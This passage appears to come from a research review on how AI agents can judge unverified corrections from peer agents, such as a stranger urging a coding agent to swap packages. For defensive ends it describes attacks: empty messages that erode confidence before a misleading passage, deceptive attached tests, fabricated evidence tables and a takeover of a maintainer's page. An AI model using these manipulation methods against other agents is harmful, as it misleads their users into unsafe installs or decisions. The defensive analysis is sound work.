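*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes an admission rule that depends on the evidence accompanying a claim and can ignore who sent it. Before a discussion starts, each agent publishes a contract listing the kinds of evidence that can change its beliefs, how much each kind changes them, which kinds take priority, and what happens when no such evidence arrives. Separate software, called a router, stores the agent's official probabilities and applies the contract. The language model can reason privately without restriction, but it can't change the official answer by announcing a new one.

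Evidence here means a record the router can validate. It can be authenticated tool output, a passage from an approved source with a fingerprint that reveals any alteration, or a signed judgement from a named model on whether a passage supports a claim. A peer's confidence or title and the size of a majority don't count. A genuine record can be out of date or concern a different question, so a contract should require evidence to be recent and tied to the current question.

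In Alqithami's example, an agent is 60% sure that a news claim is true. A peer writes that everyone agrees it's false but supplies no evidence. The router then applies the contract's fallback, which moves the probability a tenth of the way towards 50%:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59

Later, a peer supplies a validated passage that contradicts the claim. Under the contract, such evidence divides the odds by 4, so the probability falls to about 26%. "False" is now the leading hypothesis, and the router logs the passage that justified the change.

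Alqithami proves that in rounds without validated evidence, the leading hypothesis stays the same and the agent's confidence in it can't rise. Agents therefore can't become confident in a mistake just by agreeing with one another. The proof assumes that the router applies the contract faithfully and that the fallback is cautious, as it is in the example. The proof doesn't show that the agent's answer is true, because a validated passage can be wrong and a compromised validator can approve forgeries.

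The fallback in this example has a weakness that the proof doesn't rule out. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of something true and receives one misleading passage that divides its odds by 4. Its confidence falls to 69%, and it keeps its answer. But if each incoming message starts a new round, an attacker can first send ten empty messages, which lower the agent's confidence to 64%. The same passage then lowers it to 31%, and the agent reverses its answer. A contract can avoid this by leaving the probability unchanged when there is no evidence, which the proofs also allow.

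The guarantees still hold if the router wrongly rejects some good evidence, because the fallback then applies, but a true correction may take effect late or never. For example, if the coding agent's contract lets it drop a package only after a signed notice from the maintainers, it won't act on a stranger's unsupported claim, but it also won't act on a true warning that the maintainers disappeared without announcing anything. If the contract also allowed other evidence, such as two years without a release, the agent would act on more true warnings but also on some false ones, because finished packages may need no releases.

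The experiments give little reason to expect the protocol to make answers more accurate. On 200 scientific claims, it was right 53.0% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a raw baseline and 61.5% for one that used clean retrieved passages. The gain over the raw baseline came from 20 beneficial answer changes and 12 harmful ones, a difference too small to rule out chance.

### Corrections that carry their own test

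The sender's history matters less when the receiver can test a correction itself. Suppose a stranger tells a coding agent that its function returns the wrong total for an empty list, and attaches a short test. The agent can run the test. If the function fails and the test is fair, the function has a bug, even if the stranger has often been wrong before.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that applies this approach to an agent's finished work. Language models in separate roles break the work into claims, propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then computes the verdict by fixed rules, and the system saves the checks so that others can repeat them. Two of its safeguards would also suit corrections:

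- One model works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's own account, so the agent can't redefine success as whatever it managed to do.
- A check that crashes or can't run never counts in the agent's favour, and a claim that no reliable check can settle stays unverified.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on programming tasks with five recorded attempts each. On 36 tasks, some attempts passed and others failed, and the system ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of them. A method that used the same model to score each attempt did so on 24, and the strongest published version of that method did so on about 28. The system also got credit if any attempt tied for first had passed, so its lead may be partly due to ties.

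The receiver can still approve bad work if it misses a requirement or chooses an unsuitable check. A hostile sender could exploit this by attaching a test that looks relevant but proves nothing. For example, the test might call connreef with a setting it was never meant to support and present the resulting error as a defect. The receiver should decide what a fair test would be before it reads the sender's test, and run the sender's code only where it can do no harm.

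A receiving agent can check in seconds whether a function returns the right total, but some claims have no quick test. No program can determine, for example, whether a project's maintainers intend to come back. In such cases the sender may offer evidence that looks like a test result, such as a table of declining activity, and the receiver has to decide whether to believe it.

Models may be swayed by how evidence looks. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked twelve frontier models questions that nobody could reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Models could make a prediction, search the web or decline. They made a prediction 6.5% of the time when given only the question and 54.0% of the time when also given a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

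Aggarwal then compared real panels with invented ones. Models made a prediction in 24.5% of cases without a panel, 37.6% with a real panel, and 36.8% with a panel whose numbers were all invented. Three of the twelve models responded strongly to panels, while four never made a prediction with any panel.

The experiment suggests that an invented table of declining activity could make an agent more willing to act on a stranger's warning. This evidence is indirect, because the models weren't responding to peers. It also doesn't show that models would confuse useful evidence with fabricated evidence, since the real panels couldn't answer the questions either. When the same panels did contain the answer to a question, models were almost always right.

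One of Aggarwal's results suggests a possible remedy, which is to make a model say whether a question is answerable before it tries to answer. Models that did this called the question unanswerable 90% of the time, and they went on to make a prediction in only 0.4% of those cases. Similarly, before looking at the numbers, the coding agent could ask whether a table of recent activity could ever show that a project is dead.

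### Quarantine, reversible steps and loss caps

A receiver that can't tell whether a claim is true can quarantine it instead of believing or deleting it. This means storing the claim where it can't influence decisions and other agents can't read it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) lists quarantine among the options a shared memory should have when a new entry arrives, but doesn't test it. Quarantine would be most useful in systems like those Li and colleagues studied, where none of the policies could withdraw a false claim once it had entered the shared memory.

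Quarantine works only if there is a rule for ending it. The coding agent might hold the warning about connreef until its next scheduled update of the project's packages, then check again and delete the warning if there is still no evidence for it. Without such a rule, the store would slowly fill with claims that nobody examines.

When a correction seems sound, the agent can begin with a step it can undo, such as trying the replacement in a throwaway copy of the project. The copy should contain no passwords or payment keys and have no network access, because some packages run code during installation, and deleting the copy can't recover a key that a package has already sent to someone. A successful trial shows that the replacement works with the project, but not that it is safe, since a malicious package can work normally until it finds something to steal.

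A system can cap the losses when these precautions fail. Louck and colleagues describe A-VIP, their earlier system for agents that make payments, which ties each purchase to what the user authorised. A-VIP limits how much an agent can spend because of a false claim about a rival product, though it can't detect that the claim is false.

A cap on losses from acting on strangers' corrections should cover all strangers together, because one operator may use many names. An attacker could then use up the cap and leave nothing for honest strangers, but from then on the agent would be no worse off than if it ignored all strangers. The cap also has to be enforced through permissions, because an agent that gives a new package its payment keys cannot limit the loss afterwards.

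### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines these rules with some from earlier sections. It has not been tested as a whole, and the parts may work less well together than separately.

1. Split the message into separate claims. "Connreef is abandoned" and "poolwarden is a good replacement" need separate answers.
2. Before considering the sender's arguments, write down what evidence would settle each claim.
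3. Check whether the sender has standing to make each claim. If it does, the claim can count as evidence. If it doesn't, keep only the question the claim raises, and leave out the sender's wording.
4. Decide whether the question is worth checking, given the cost of a check, the possible losses and anything known about the sender, such as its conformity record. Count messages that may share a source as one.
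5. Look for the evidence from step 2 in places the sender doesn't control. If the sender attached a test, make sure it tests the right thing and run it in isolation.
6. If no check settles the claim, mark it as unverified, quarantine it and keep the current choice. Tell the user if ignoring a true warning could do serious harm.
7. If the claim holds up, choose what to do about it as a new decision. The sender's proposal is only one of the options.
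8. Try the chosen option in an isolated copy, within the cap on losses. Use it on a live system only if the evidence also passes the action threshold for that system.
9. Record how the correction turned out. Lower the sender's weight more for a false correction than you would raise it for a true one.

Software other than the deciding agent should carry out the first three steps, so that the agent never reads a persuasive but inadmissible sentence. Those steps are also the least reliable part of the procedure, because they depend on a language model to identify the claims. When Louck and colleagues ran their check with two different models on 600 real pairs, each model flagged about 1% of the pairs, but only two of the eight pairs flagged in total were flagged by both.

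### The same warning, true and false

Suppose the coding agent is about to install connreef when a stranger writes that connreef is abandoned and the agent should install poolwarden instead. The registry entries and the sender's excuse in the false case come from Louck and colleagues, and the other details below are invented.

In the true case, the sender is another company's agent that ran into the problem in its own project. The software splits the message in two and records that a notice from connreef's maintainers, or a deprecation flag set by the registry, would settle the first claim. The sender has no authority to declare connreef abandoned, so the software passes on only the question of whether connreef is still maintained. Under the earlier figures, where one stranger in five is hostile, a warning like this justifies a check that costs 5.

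The agent finds the project's page through the registry, without following any link in the message. The page has a notice from the maintainers, dated eight months ago, that they have stopped work. If such a notice is a hundred times as likely when connreef is the wrong choice as when it is the right one, the chance that connreef is the wrong choice rises from 20% to 96%.

This gives the agent no information about poolwarden, so it compares poolwarden with two other packages and a library the project already uses. Poolwarden suits the project best, its code contains nothing suspicious, and the project's tests pass with it in an isolated copy. The agent still needs to be about 83% sure that the change is sound before installing poolwarden on a live system that holds payment keys, so it may need to inspect the code more thoroughly or get the user's approval first.

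If the maintainers had disappeared without posting a notice, the agent would have found nothing to confirm or refute the warning. It would have quarantined the warning, even though it was true, and installed an abandoned package.

In the false case, the sender is poolwarden's publisher. The registry lists a recent release of connreef and no deprecation flag, but the publisher claims that the recent releases are only security fixes for an old branch. An agent that read this claim first might dismiss the release date, so the agent doing the check receives only the question. It reads connreef's release notes, finds two new features in the latest version, and concludes that the project is active. The agent installs connreef, and the publisher's weight falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If the release notes had been too vague to settle the question, the agent would still have installed connreef, because an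 unverified claim doesn't change the current choice.

An attacker who took over connreef itself, as a malicious developer took over event-stream, could get much further. They could announce on its official page that the project has moved to a new package. The attacker would then have standing, and the announcement would be the evidence that the agent decided in advance to accept. The agent would have to find the malicious code by inspecting the new package, because code that waits for payment keys would do nothing unusual in an isolated copy without any keys.
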